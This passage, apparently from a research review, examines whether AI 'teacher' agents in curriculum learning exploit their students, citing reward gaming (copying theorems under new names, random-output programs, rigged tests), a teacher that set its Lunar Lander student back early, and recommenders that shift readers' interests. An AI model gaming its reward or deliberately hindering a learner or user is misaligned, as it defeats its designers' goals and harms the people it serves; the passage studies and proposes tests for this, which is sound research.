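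This depends on judging the teachers by their own reward. But designers usually tune these systems by how well students do on test tasks, which favours teachers whose students learn. Mediratta and colleagues, for example, tuned theirs on a few race tracks and mazes.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, in which learners move between copies of the environment, so a different learner collects the benefit of each investment. In the simple tests, this lowered cooperation to near the ordinary level, though in one setting it stayed as high as 20 per cent. For teachers, this would mean rotating students. SOAR's resets have a similar effect, since a teacher gains no advantage by leaving its student weak.

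The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news service, where the articles shown changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that weak learners may not show the problem.

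Later work has taken up the idea, mostly outside teaching. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), lists such self-caused shifts and goal misgeneralization as the two main challenges when a system's data change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that most recommender systems in use optimise engagement myopically, and that standard training of language models on human feedback is similar because it treats each reply as a single action. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study models whose predictions change a population that is also drifting for other reasons, and work out when repeated retraining can keep up. A teacher faces a similar difficulty when its student would have improved without it.

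### Planned exploitation or poor optimisation

When a teacher earns reward while its student stops learning, the teacher may have learned to keep the student weak to earn later rewards, or it may have trained badly, on a reward that measures the wrong thing. These problems need different fixes, because better training would reduce the second but worsen the first.

PAIRED's teacher gets no credit for later levels, so its training couldn't have favoured a plan to keep the gap open in the car race. The failure looks like exploitation because the gap stayed open for the rest of training and the teacher kept earning reward from it. An entropy bonus also largely fixed the failure, although the teacher's reward still came from the same gap. If the incentive to keep the gap open had caused the failure, a teacher that explored more should have exploited the gap better.

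Poor measurement explains several other cases. *DiscoGen* (2026), a collection of machine learning research tasks, describes the rewards used in environment design as ranging from regret, which has a theoretical basis, to rules of thumb like positive value loss. In tests by Rutherford and colleagues, the usual approximations of regret worked poorly, while nearly exact regret worked well. Some teachers learned to game their reward, such as the one that copied theorems under new names and perhaps the one that wrote programs with random output. Both tricks earn reward immediately, whatever the student learns later. The same is true of the rigged tests that Wei and colleagues describe, though their tunnel-vision teacher would at least have to follow the student's progress.

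Only teachers with long horizons could plan ahead, and most of them have no incentive to hold the student back. The teachers of Narvekar and Stone and of Lewandowski and colleagues lose reward for every extra step or round. The teacher of Li and colleagues is the exception, because its fairness penalty gave it an incentive to set the student back early on, and it did so in Lunar Lander. This is the most suspicious case on record because a planning teacher would behave this way, though an accident in early training could look the same.

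The evidence therefore suggests that weak optimisation and poor proxies caused nearly all the recorded failures. It is a weaker guide to what better teachers would do, because few of the teachers studied had both the foresight and the incentive to exploit a student. None of the studies of teachers described here tested for planned exploitation. Krueger and colleagues ran the closest tests, but on other kinds of learner.

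In a small world, it would take little compute to test teachers by training one with students that learn and another with students whose updates are switched off. In the example with carry-over, a frozen student's regret stays at 0.7 on A and 0.6 on B, so any teacher that maximises its reward sets A. A teacher that sets A for frozen students but starts with B for students that can learn is avoiding A because of what they would learn from it. For the Lunar Lander teacher, it would be enough to train it again with $\gamma$ at 0 and, separately, without the fairness penalty. If the early drop disappeared in both cases, the teacher had probably been making its students worse to get the later rewards.
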